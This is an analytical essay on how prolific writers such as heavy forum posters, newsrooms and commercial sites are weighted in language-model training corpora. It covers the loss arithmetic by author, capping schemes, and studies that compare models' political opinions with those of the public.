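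Two other recent corpora do list Reddit or Stack Exchange separately. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes a mix of 60 billion tokens for small research models, with 11.9% from Reddit, 8.1% from books and 6.0% from Wikipedia. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) trains a compact model to classify and compare texts. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied about 2.6% of its first-stage data and less than 1% of its last-stage data. Both corpora are far smaller than Olmo 3's mix, so they are weak evidence of what large models use.

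The amount of forum text among general web pages is harder to find. *Organize the Web* (2025) offers a way to sort pages by format as well as topic, but Ettinger and colleagues sorted theirs only by topic. The best available estimate comes from a different web corpus, HPLT, which Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues used in *Register Always Matters* (2025). A classifier had labelled each English document in that corpus by type.

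| Type of text in HPLT's English pages | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Encyclopaedias and information sites | 695 billion |
| News and blogs | 545 billion |
| Advertisements and commercial sites | 421 billion |
| Reviews, opinion blogs and sermons | 416 billion |
| Discussion forums | 314 billion |
| Machine translation | 306 billion |
| Instructions and recipes | 100 billion |
| Interviews and speeches | 32 billion |
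| Song lyrics and poems | 20 billion |

Forums make up about 11% of the total. This figure is approximate because documents with two labels count twice and documents without a label are missing. The data had also not yet gone through the usual cleaning, which might remove more forum text than news or reference text.

Myntti and colleagues then trained small models on different types of text and tested them on standard questions about science, common sense and general knowledge. Forum text produced one of the weaker models, and adding it to a mix of the better types lowered the average score. Opinion text did surprisingly well, while news did badly. A developer who follows these scores would give more weight to frequent opinion bloggers and less to forum regulars and reporters. Forum text might still help a model converse or understand how people argue, which the tests didn't measure.

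Another way to choose pages is by their site's position in the web's network of links. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) scored websites this way in *Hubs or Fringes*. Facebook had the highest score in their list of examples, and personal writing sites were among the lowest. Taking half of the text from central sites and half from peripheral ones raised the average test score from 39.8% to 41.4%. This method is still a proposal, but depending on which sites it favoured, it could move weight from the busiest users of big platforms to people with their own websites, or the other way round.

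### What closed developers disclose

For most commercial models, outsiders can't make a table like the one for Olmo 3. Deas and colleagues could not examine the pretraining data of GPT-4o or Llama 3 because it isn't available. OpenAI did describe GPT-3's quality filter well enough for Gururangan and colleagues to rebuild it, but it did not say where the books in the training data came from. The developers of several prominent models mention filters, but Lucy and colleagues found that later descriptions were sometimes too vague to reproduce or missing altogether.

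Open corpora are a reasonable guide to the general method, since many of them start from the same crawls, but a poor guide to what share of a corpus comes from forums. A company with a Reddit licence may use far more Reddit text than Olmo 3 did, and may use it differently.

### Prolific writers outside social media

Heavy forum posters share a training corpus with other prolific writers, including newsrooms. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the 311,000 web domains in OpenWebText supplied 75% of its documents. The ten largest domains, led by the BBC and the *Guardian*, supplied about a tenth of the documents. Newsrooms are small, and their staff differ from the public in some respects. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37% of the American population but 17% of newsroom staff and 13% of newsroom leaders.

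L. Ron Hubbard and Danielle Steel, both famous for how much they published, are among the most common authors in Books3, a large collection of books that several developers used. A small group of people does much of the editing on Wikipedia, and the most active of them write about nearly everything. But Wikipedia is such a small part of Olmo 3's training mix that even its heaviest editors contribute little text. They had more influence on GPT-3's filter, which used their articles as examples of good writing.

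Commercial sites are probably the most underestimated group. A company can publish thousands of product descriptions. Three-quarters of the websites in *AboutMe* belonged to organisations, and HPLT has about a third more advertising and commercial text than forum text.

These writers work under different rules and for different reasons. Reporters have editors, style guides and salaries, and Wikipedia editors have to cite sources and accept that strangers can undo their work. Companies want to sell things, while forum regulars may want attention or simply enjoy arguing. There is little reason to expect these writers to share the partisanship of people who post about politics every day, although they may well have other biases. Newspapers, for example, may give more space to the concerns of educated people in cities.

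A prolific writer can also have far more influence on one subject than on the whole body of text. The essay *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* gives the example of Cicero, who wrote 10% of all surviving Latin but whose works contain 70% of the surviving uses of the word "republic". He therefore used the word about 21 times as often, per word of text, as the other surviving authors did. Similarly, a few obsessive posters could write a tiny part of a corpus but most of its text on a minor political controversy.

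### Machine-written text

Programs can now write more than any person, and model developers commission much of this text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models trained partly on Nemotron-CC, a public web dataset. After its developers discarded the lower-quality parts, about three-quarters of the remaining tokens were machine-written. The machine-written text consisted of rephrased web pages, translations into English, and questions and answers that a model generated from web pages.

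Olmo 3's main pretraining mix has no synthetic source, though some of its web pages are probably machine-written. In the next training stage, sources that Ettinger and colleagues label as synthetic make up about 57% of the mix.

One of these sources reintroduces Reddit text. Ettinger and colleagues took posts and comments from subreddits on academic subjects and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turn them into multiple-choice questions. These questions made up 5.9% of the data for that stage. A prolific contributor to a chemistry subreddit could therefore influence what Olmo 3 learns about chemistry. But the conversion probably removes most of the contributor's tone, and the selected subreddits exclude most political argument.

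If a program rephrases each page once, a person who wrote 200 pages still supplies the claims on all 200, but the program supplies the wording, as it does for everyone else's pages. A prolific poster's opinions could therefore survive rewriting better than a hostile style.

Machine-generated text also enters training corpora without anyone planning it. HPLT contains almost as much machine translation as forum text, and *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* warns that language models increasingly write the text that later models learn from. A forum bot that uses a language model would look like a very prolific poster, and an extractor that drops usernames would remove the best clue that it is a bot.

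### Missing author names

To calculate what share of a corpus its top 1% of authors wrote, researchers need to know who wrote each text. Gururangan and colleagues say it was difficult to study the writers directly because the main text sources were so large and lacked information about authors. Lucy and colleagues found that crawled pages lack consistent information about users, so they used websites' self-descriptions instead.

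Source data often includes the names of the people who wrote the text. For example, each record in the Reddit archive that *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* used includes the author, the subreddit and the time of posting. Researchers could run Olmo 3's published filters on such an archive, keeping the names, and compare how much text the filters remove from the top 1% of commenters and from everyone else. They would first have to assemble the comments into threads, because the filters work on whole pages.

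Counting documents or domains doesn't show how much of a corpus each person wrote. *Know thy corpus!* points out that a Wikipedia article has many authors, while one person usually writes each text in other web collections. Forum threads are an important exception, since several people write in each one. Domains also combine many people's writing, because the BBC employs many writers and a blogging platform hosts thousands of unrelated people. The closest measurement of a top share is that 1% of domains supplied 75% of OpenWebText, but this describes publishers, and the figure for people could be very different.

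As a rough guess, the top 1% of forum writers would account for about 2% of Olmo 3's training mix through their forum posts alone. This assumes that forums made up 11% of Olmo 3's general web pages, as they do in HPLT, and so supplied about 500 billion tokens, or 8% of the mix. It also assumes that the top 1% wrote a quarter of that text, because Reddit's top 1% wrote a quarter of its comments in one month. Both assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since filters may remove more forum text than other text and heavy posters may write shorter comments. But 2% of the mix is about 125 billion tokens, roughly 50 times what Olmo 3 took from Wikipedia.

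## How training weights each writer

Writers' names are mostly gone by the time training starts. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually shuffle the documents and process each one separately. The program therefore has no information showing that 160 comments came from one person. The arithmetic of training, rather than anyone's choice, then determines how much each writer counts.

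### The loss, regrouped by author

Training tries to lower a number called the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident correct prediction costs little and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Over a corpus of T tokens, the average loss is

$$L(\theta) \;=\; -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

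where θ stands for the model's weights, x_t is a token and x_{<t} is the text before it. Somebody wrote each token, so one can add up the same terms author by author. If author i wrote w_i tokens, and L_i is the average loss on them, then

$$L(\theta) \;=\; \sum_i \frac{w_i}{T}\,L_i(\theta)$$

Grouping the loss by writer changes only the order of addition. Each writer's weight is w_i/T, the number of tokens they wrote divided by the total. A loss that counted people equally would instead give each of the n writers a weight of 1/n.

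For training, w_i is the author's volume of text in the final mix. If a developer repeats a page seven times, every comment on it counts seven times, and if a filter removes the page, its comments don't count.

A writer's share of the loss differs slightly from their share of the influence, because a token that the model already predicts well barely changes it. Someone who posts the same slogan every day soon becomes predictable, and the thousandth copy teaches the model little beyond how common the slogan is. But when the preceding text gives no clue about the writer, each writer's weight has its full effect. If every comment on the town forum began "On closing the high street, I am" and continued with either "for" or "against", the model would learn to give "against" a probability of 69%, although only 31% of the writers would have said it. This is because the loss is lowest when the model's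 probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

### How far the average moves

Let v be a writer's position on some scale, and let E mean the average over writers. The text-weighted mean is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i} \;=\; \frac{E[wv]}{E[w]} \;=\; E[v] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,v)}{E[w]}$$

The last step uses the definition of covariance, Cov(w,v) = E[wv] − E[w]E[v]. Covariance is also the correlation r multiplied by the two standard deviations. Writing CV(w) for the standard deviation of volume divided by its mean gives a more useful form:

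$$\text{text-weighted mean} \;=\; \text{person-weighted mean} \;+\; r \times CV(w) \times SD(v)$$

For the 45 people who wrote on the town forum, CV is 2.19, the standard deviation of opposition is 0.46, and r is 0.37. Their product is 0.38, which matches the increase of 38 percentage points from 31% to 69%.

On a real site, r is probably much smaller and CV larger. The lognormal fit to Reddit's comments, with s = 1.75, gives a CV of √(exp(s²) − 1), or about 4.5. A correlation of 0.05 between volume and opinion then moves the mean by about 0.23 standard deviations. Most researchers would call that correlation negligible, and a survey of 1,000 people could easily miss it.

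The CV of 4.5 depends on the fitted curve, but Reddit's observed top shares imply a CV of at least 2.7 whatever the curve, which would make the shift at least 0.14. Researchers often take the logarithm of activity before correlating it with other variables. If opinion and log activity both follow bell curves, the same shift of 0.23 would appear in their results as a correlation of about 0.13.

Kumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.01 between posting and toxic behaviour on Reddit. A correlation with raw counts is usually a poor summary because a few enormous accounts dominate it, but it is useful here because the same accounts dominate the text. If the correlation holds for toxicity per comment, and CV is 4.5, prolific posters shift the average toxicity of the text by less than 0.05 standard deviations. The data cover 18 months, so CV was probably higher, but the shift would be small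 even if CV were doubled.

For a view that people either hold or don't, we can work with groups instead of the correlation. Suppose the most prolific tenth of writers produce 68% of the text, as on Reddit, and 30% of them hold a strong view, compared with 10% of everyone else. Suppose also that within each group, people with the view write as much as people without it.

| Writers | Share of people | Share of text | Hold the view | Added to the share of people | Added to the share of text |
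|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 10% | 68% | 30% | 3.0% | 20.4% |
| Everyone else | 90% | 32% | 10% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| All writers | 100% | 100% | | 12.0% | 23.6% |

The view belongs to 12% of the people but accounts for 23.6% of the text. Its share nearly doubles even though seven in ten of the prolific posters don't hold it. With a coefficient of variation of 4.5 in how much people post, the correlation between holding the view and posting more is about 0.08. That is not as small as it sounds, because a yes-or-no view can't correlate perfectly with such a skewed quantity. Even if everyone in the top tenth of posters held the view and nobody else did, the correlation would be only 0.43.

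Where heavy posters are milder than light ones, as they seemed to be in some Reddit discussions, r in the formula is negative and the text is milder on average than its writers.

### Strong views at both ends

Prolific posters can also widen the spread of opinion in text without changing the average. If opinion v is scored −1, 0 or +1, and the strong views in the worked case are split evenly between the two ends, the mean is zero whether one counts people or text. But the 12% of people at the ends write 23.6% of the text, so the standard deviation is 0.35 across people and 0.49 across text. Volume is uncorrelated with v here but correlated with v², the squared distance from the middle, and the same formula applies to v².

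Training on this text would not make a model favor either side, but the model's continuations of comments on the subject would be strongly worded about twice as often.

This may be the more dependable of the two effects. In Törnberg's surveys, people who posted often about politics were more partisan than others in both 2020 and 2024, but the side that dominated political posts on Twitter/X switched from Democrats to Republicans. Text collected over the whole period could have a wider spread of partisan feeling than the public has, but very little net lean toward either party.

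### How many writers the text is worth

If volume and opinion are unrelated, the expected shift is zero. The actual shift in any one corpus won't be exactly zero, because a few busy people may happen to hold unusual views. The effective number of writers measures how much room there is for this kind of luck:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \;=\; \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \;=\; \frac{n}{1+CV(w)^2}$$

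For lognormal activity, this simplifies to n × exp(−s²), so the 2.5 million accounts that commented on Reddit in January 2015 count as about 117,000 equally active ones. Without the lognormal assumption, the observed shares still put the number below 300,000.

The effective number of writers is 95% below the actual number, but 117,000 is still a very large sample. The typical chance shift is SD(v) divided by the square root of the effective number, or 0.003 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.05 between v and how much people write causes a shift nearly 80 times as large. For a whole site, then, a systematic difference between heavy and light posters matters much more than any one person's quirks. The busiest account left in that month's data wrote 0.03% of the comments.

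Small groups, by contrast, can have very few effective writers. The town forum's 45 writers count as about eight. In the narcolepsy group, ten of 774 members wrote 35% of the comments, so the effective number can't exceed 78, however evenly the others wrote. Moltbook is an extreme case. It has roughly 39,000 commenting accounts, but one of them wrote about 8% of the comments, which by itself limits the effective number to at most 162.

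Millions of people have written about whether taxes are too high, but a few dozen may have written nearly everything in a model's training data about a dispute inside one gaming community. One of them may have written a fifth of it. If that person is wrong or eccentric, there is little other text to correct the impression.

### Inferring who is writing

A model predicts each token from the text before it, which usually contains clues about the writer, such as spelling, slang, temper, subject and page layout. It can therefore write in different voices, so the corpus average matters much less than it would if the model had to use one voice for everything.

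Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put this formally. For a context c and a next utterance u,

$$p(u \mid c) \;=\; \int p(u \mid c, z)\;p(z \mid c)\;dz$$

Here z is the writer's hidden state, including beliefs, mood and aims. The first factor describes what a writer in that state would say next. The second is the probability that such a writer produced the text so far. A base model can learn both from ordinary next-token prediction, even though nobody labels z in the data.

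Posting volume enters through the second factor. Before any clues, a type of writer is as likely as its share of the text, and each clue then revises that estimate. In the worked case, the model should start with a 23.6% chance that the writer holds the strong view, whereas counting each person once would give 12%. If the comment opens with a phrase that people with the view use four times as often as others do, the two estimates become 55% and 35%. If they use it 50 times as often, the estimates become 94% and 87%. The weaker clue therefore widens the gap due to volume from about 12 percentage points to 20, while the stronger one narrows it to 7.

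There is decent evidence that models do something like this. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on five sets of conversations, including 1,024 taken from Reddit. The base models predicted human replies about as well as their own, as one would expect if the two came from similar distributions. The post-trained models predicted their own replies very well and human ones much less well. The study also measured how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones, with 1 meaning indistinguishable. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit and on two collections of chats with AI systems.

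A high score on that measure shows that the model matches the text. The human comparison set consists of replies from sampled conversations, and a person who replies more often is presumably more likely to be in it. A model could therefore score well because it reproduces the overweighting of prolific posters. Kang and colleagues leave open which groups are over- or under-represented in the mixture.

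Knowing more about the author helps with prediction. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) notes that one can often guess who wrote a message from its content alone. Soni and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1, an openly available model with 8 billion weights, on text from 117,656 people, placing each person's texts one after another so that the model could use the earlier ones to predict the later ones. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations. Its score rose from 47.5 to 54.7 out of 100 for identifying a blogger's occupation, and from 64.3 to 67.1 for identifying a tweeter's stance on subjects such as abortion.

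Most of the gain on occupation came from giving the model more of the blogger's text, since the original Llama scored 53.6 with the same text and no extra training. On stance, the extra text alone made the original Llama slightly worse. A model without the extra training evidently picks up some things about a writer more readily than others.

Models also blend writers to some extent. In *FAVoR* (2026), Han, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to continue posts by 50 bloggers. Given the first 96 tokens of an unfamiliar post, the model wrote the rest, and a style classifier guessed which blogger the continuation resembled. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The classifier identified the right blogger 25% of the time when one model was trained on everyone's posts together, and 40% when each blogger had a separate model with an additional push towards that blogger's style.

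The shared model inferred a good deal from 96 tokens but still drifted towards a common style. Giving each blogger equal weight didn't prevent the drift. When Han and colleagues trained on each person's text separately and averaged the resulting updates equally, accuracy was only 20%. Equal weights change whose text counts most, but the model may still blend the writers together. The experiment concerned style, and a model might blend opinions more or less than punctuation.

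### The assistant's persona

Chatbot users normally want one consistent voice. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training provides this by making the personality part of z largely independent of the context. The mixture therefore affects the finished assistant mainly through the persona that post-training selects.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends while keeping the same persona, provided their values stay consistent. The paper describes a hypothesis that post-training builds the assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas, and that the assistant inherits its values from those fragments. According to *R²A* (2026), the related Persona Selection Model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed in 2026, similarly holds that pretraining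 gives a model the capacity to simulate many personas, while post-training and the conversation together shape the one it expresses.

Neither account requires writers to contribute fragments in proportion to how much they write. Post-training rewards polite, helpful answers, which should favour traits from people who write that way. Someone who often explains boiler faults seems a likelier source than someone who often argues about immigration, even if the arguer wrote ten times as much. But the explainer has political views too, and if people who write long, patient answers online tend to share an outlook, an assistant could acquire that outlook along with the patience. The prolific writers who most influence an assistant's values might then be quite different from those who dominate political threads.

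### From a share of the text to a preferred answer

Experiments that vary the mix of opinions in training data come closest to testing how the average opinion in a corpus affects a model's leaning. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough of these in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differed, including 200 that divided Democrats from Republicans. They set some questions aside and reworded each of the others 25 ways. From these they built 11 training sets, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion weights on each set, using several methods.

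When the models answered the reworded questions directly, a majority opinion in the training data became a larger majority in their answers. This was still true when Liu and colleagues measured the full probabilities instead of only the top answer, and when they mixed the opinions with unrelated tasks. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers roughly matched the training mix. On the questions that Liu and colleagues had set aside, the models' answers shifted in the same direction, but less. Most of the shift came as a group's share rose from 30% to 70%, with little change beyond that.

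If pretraining behaves similarly, the effect of prolific posters depends on whether they turn a minority view into a majority. On the town forum they do, so the model's preferred answer would flip, and the exaggeration would then strengthen the new preference. In the worked case, the strong view rises from 12% to 23.6% but remains a minority. A model that exaggerates majorities might then express it less often than the people who wrote the text, so prolific posters could double a view's share of the corpus without making it more common in the model's direct answers.

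This experiment measured the share of examples supporting each group, but the examples had no authors attached. The loss contains no author term, so a 70% share should have the same effect whether one person or 70 people wrote it, as long as the wording is equally varied. One person's writing is usually less varied, because they repeat favourite phrases and stay on favourite subjects. The examples were also neat survey questions, while opinions in a pretraining corpus are scattered through threads, reviews and sermons, where the context reveals more about the writer.

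Liu and colleagues then tried to remove the leanings. A second round of training on example answers did so, whatever the starting point, when the new examples were nearly balanced. Training the model to prefer one answer over another preserved more of the original leaning, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing examples to become neutral. Whether a leaning from pretraining survives may therefore depend on which methods a developer uses afterwards and whether the later data covers the same subjects.

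Political leanings also spread through text that contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues had partisan models answer questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, then trained smaller models on those answers. In every combination tested, the smaller models' answers to the survey questions moved towards the side of the model they were trained on. Machine-written training text, such as the quiz questions in Olmo 3's data, may therefore carry the leaning of the model that wrote it.

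### Repetition and rare subjects

Repetition gives prolific posters a further advantage on obscure subjects. A claim that appears once in trillions of tokens changes the model only slightly, and later training can overwrite that change. If one person makes the claim in 300 threads, the model gets 300 chances to learn it. It gets only one chance to learn each claim when a hundred occasional writers all say different things about the same subject.

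*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) examines which rules a small model retains through pretraining, with a focus on frequency. It measures how often the corpus supports a rule per token, then tests the model on sentences where the rule conflicts with a more superficial cue. In a corpus of simple stories, for example, about one token in 600 supports the rule that pronouns match a character's gender. The tests allow for a model that still handles the construction but no longer follows the rule. Similarly, a model may keep the ability to write in a group's voice after competing text has changed what it says by default, although this is only an analogy from grammar to opinion.

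Privacy researchers also take the influence of single writers seriously, because models can memorise training data. *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (2022) notes that one user may contribute thousands of tokens, so protecting each record separately protects the most prolific writers least.

Still, how often a source appears in training data is a poor guide to whether a model prefers it, since a source can appear often because people keep complaining about it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that language models prefer some news sources over others. To look for an explanation, it counted how often each source appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten widely used corpora. Several sources with high counts ranked low with the models, so this count could not explain the preferences.

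Repetition in a prompt can also affect a model after training. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models prompts containing conflicting tables of facts. In some prompts, a government registry's table conflicted with a social media user's table, which appeared twice. The repetition swayed the models, even though the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. Telling one family of models to consider credibility and repetition weakened the effect but did not restore their original ranking of sources. A chatbot summarising a live thread could therefore give too much weight to the thread's most frequent poster, even if training had weighted every writer equally.

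### Six communities, six models

An older experiment shows how readily a model takes on the character of a forum. In *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, Wald and Pfahler (2023) trained six copies of GPT-Neo, a base model with 1.3 billion weights, each on posts and comments from a different source. Two sources were religious forums, one Christian and one Muslim. The other four came from Reddit and covered share trading, cryptocurrency, Covid-19 in general and opposition to Covid restrictions. Each dataset contained between 1.5 and 2.8 million examples.

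They then gave every model 266 prompts about social groups, such as "What do you think about" followed by a group's name, and collected 50 replies to each. An automatic tool scored the replies from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

| Model | Replies about Christians | Replies about Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo before further training | 0.300 | 0.170 |
| Trained on the Christian forum | 0.316 | 0.080 |
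| Trained on the Muslim forum | 0.174 | 0.143 |
| Trained on the subreddit against Covid restrictions | 0.119 | −0.018 |
| Trained on the share-trading subreddit | −0.059 | −0.066 |

Training on the Christian forum widened GPT-Neo's existing gap by about 80%, while training on the Muslim forum nearly closed it. Wald and Pfahler acknowledge that the scores are crude, because the tool counts words such as "poor" as negative regardless of context and the replies often repeat words from the prompt. Comparing groups within one model is safer than comparing models, since a subreddit about a disease will sound gloomier than most.

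Training separate copies also meant that each model had only one community to imitate in its new training, whereas a single model trained on all six could have learned to tell them apart from context. The experiment therefore shows how a community's text can affect a model when it is the last text the model trains on, but gives little evidence of how much that text would matter as a small part of a large corpus.

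The results also don't separate the influence of a community's busiest posters from that of its other members. Wald and Pfahler removed the user names and didn't limit how much text came from each person. They report that nearly every reply from the share-trading model was abusive or dealt with banning someone from Reddit. Ordinary members don't write many ban notices, so a few moderators, or a moderation bot, may have noticeably influenced that model.

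### Capping or equalising each author's text

Developers could change each writer's weight if they kept the authors' names. Limiting every Reddit account to 43 comments a month, the number needed to enter the top tenth in January 2015, would reduce the top tenth's share of the comments from 68% to about 41%. The strong view in the worked case would fall from 23.6% of the text to 18%. The limit would discard 46% of the comments and still leave half of the excess over 12%.

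Dividing each author's loss by the amount they wrote would remove the whole excess without discarding any text. But one person's only comment, a single line, would then count as much as another person's 500 comments combined, which makes poor use of the text. Weighting authors by the square root of their volume is a compromise that halves the shift if opinion and log activity follow bell curves. None of these methods gives any weight to lurkers.

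Privacy research already uses such limits, and Google has launched a language model with a formal privacy guarantee for each user, according to *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning*. The limits are meant to stop a model from revealing that a particular person's text was in its training data. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, tested two methods on emails from Enron, an American energy company. The median sender had written two of the emails and the busiest had written 5,049, or 2% of the total. That sender alone keeps the effective number of writers below 2,300, out of about 18,000.

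Their first method keeps at most a fixed number of emails per sender. They measured the results by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Without the random noise that privacy protection adds, perplexity was 23.0 with two emails per sender, 19.9 with five and 19.5 with ten. The improvement from five to ten was small, so a fairly tight cap may worsen a model's predictions only slightly. But Enron's emails are a narrow test, and the model was the smallest version of GPT-2.

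The second method draws senders at random, samples some emails from each and averages the adjustments per sender before combining them. This is close to the person-weighted loss, because someone with 5,000 emails has no more influence than someone with five. An earlier system for recognising writing style, described in *Understanding writing style in social media with a supervised contrastively pre-trained transformer* (2023), similarly treated each author, instead of each document, as one data point in training. But it included only authors with more than 16 texts, so it gave equal weight to fairly prolific authors and left out everyone else.

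Capping how much text each writer contributes can reduce the quality of the data as well as the amount. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making private synthetic data, warns that people who contribute more may also contribute better data. That seems likely on a programming help site, where the top contributors are often experts, and less likely in the comments under news articles.

Limiting each writer's share is harder with forum threads, because each thread has several authors. If a busy member has reached the limit, the developer must either drop whole threads, including other people's comments, or remove only that member's comments and leave gaps in the conversation. *It's My Data Too* (2025) examines examples that belong to more than one user, and finds that keeping as many examples as possible under a cap favours those with fewer users. On a forum, this would favour quiet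 exchanges between two people rather than large arguments, which would change the subjects and tone of the corpus as well as its authorship.

None of these experiments measured values. Chua and colleagues measured perplexity, and Han and colleagues measured style. Soni and colleagues, who grouped text by author but didn't try to give each author equal weight, measured how well a model classified texts and people. No published experiment appears to have trained two copies of a model on the same text, one with the ordinary loss and one with equal weight for each author, and then compared their answers to opinion questions.

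## Whether models' opinions resemble those of frequent posters

If prolific posters influence which views a model favours, a base model trained on their text should express strong views more often than the public does, because people who post often about politics have stronger feelings about the parties than others do. When a prompt looks like a comment section, the model should sound more hostile than the average member of that site. It should also put Democrats and Republicans further apart than they really are. Models' views should also shift when the mix of people posting changes. Political posts on Twitter/X went from mostly Democratic to mostly Republican between 2020 and 2024, so a model trained on the later posts should lean further right than one trained on the earlier posts, even if the public's opinions stayed the same.

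Most of the relevant evidence comes from studies of whether models could stand in for survey respondents. These studies weren't designed to measure the influence of frequent posters, so their results usually fit several explanations.

### Scoring a model against the public

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, compares nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public and with 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. The study uses 1,498 questions from 15 Pew surveys. For each question, the researchers excluded the option of refusing to answer, rescaled the model's probabilities for the other options to add up to 100%, and compared these percentages with the answers Pew had collected.

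Their score takes the order of the answers into account. If everybody answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all". The researchers therefore calculated how much probability they would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn the model's answers into the public's. This quantity is the Wasserstein distance, W. With N possible answers, it can't exceed N − 1, so the score for one question is

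$$\text{alignment} \;=\; 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

A model's overall score is the average over all questions, and a perfect match would score 1. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any of the models. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

### Flat answers and sharp answers

The base models gave opinions closest to those of people with moderate views and low incomes, and of Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's smallest base model, for example, scored 0.822 for similarity to moderates, 0.811 to very conservative people and 0.791 to very liberal ones. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models resembled each other because they all learned from snapshots of the internet, and so from similar groups of writers. Taken at face value, this contradicts the prediction about strong views,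 since heavy political posters are more partisan than the public and these models looked more moderate.

However, the score favours a model that gives no clear answer. Suppose 40% of the public choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. A model that gives every option 25% would score 0.83, about as high as the base models' best scores. The same model would score only 0.64 against a partisan group that splits 70%, 20%, 7% and 3%. A base model that barely understands the question and spreads its probability almost evenly would therefore appear to hold moderate opinions.

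*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate human behaviour, found that base models were more accurate on questions that divided people, while post-trained models were more accurate on questions where people largely agreed. This fits the explanation above. We would expect this result if base models spread their probability widely and post-trained models concentrate it, whether or not either kind knows much about public opinion.

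The answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of people who were liberal, well educated and well off. One of the models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and it did so for approval of President Joe Biden. It scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with very conservative people, and the base models scored higher with both groups. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model disagrees with most people. In the invented example above, a model that always gave the public's most common answer would score only 0.67.

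To separate political lean from missing disagreement, Santurkar and colleagues also compared text-davinci-003 with an exaggerated version of each group, in which nearly everyone gave the group's most common answer. On contentious subjects, the model matched the exaggerated liberals and moderates well. It leaned towards these groups politically and also left out the disagreement within them.

The people who rated answers during post-training probably contributed to the lean. According to a published description, OpenAI's raters were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65, although OpenAI may have used different raters for the models in this study. AI21's post-trained model, however, behaved much like the base models. So post-training can change which groups a model resembles, but the size of the change depends on the developer's methods and perhaps on the raters it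 hires.

### The political lean of the training text

These models are now several generations old, and the researchers couldn't examine their training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied three open model families, Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, whose training corpora don't overlap. They randomly sampled documents, leaving out code and mathematics, and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

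| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Olmo 3, next pretraining stage | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3, example answers for post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3, preferred and rejected answers for post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

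Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, most of all in the post-training data. The true left-to-right ratios may be higher, because the classifier was more likely to miss left-leaning documents. In a test on news articles labelled by people, it found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the training data with the models' answers. They took 239 statements, on matters such as free childcare, from European websites that help voters choose a party, and asked each model to respond to many rewordings of each. This gave them each model's stance on eight broad issues, including migration, the environment and social welfare. They measured the training data's stance by subtracting the number of documents opposing a position from the number supporting it, then dividing by the sum of the two.

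Across the eight issues, the stances in the data and in the models had an average correlation of 0.88. Olmo 3's base model already had a correlation of 0.92 with its main pretraining corpus. The example answers used in post-training took a significantly stronger stance than pretraining text on five of the eight issues, always in the same direction. Post-training therefore seems unlikely to have created the lean, although it may well have strengthened it.

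A correlation across eight issues is limited evidence, and base models often give unclear answers. Pythia's answers showed no clear stance on four issues, and its correlation of 0.66 could be due to chance. The stances in the pretraining corpora were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between corpora. If a model has a correlation of 0.92 with its own corpus, and that corpus has a correlation of 0.96 with another, the model must have a correlation of at least 0.77 with the other corpus, even if it wasn't trained on it. So the high correlations don't show that each model got its stances from its own data. Ceron and colleagues stress that they found an association, not a cause.

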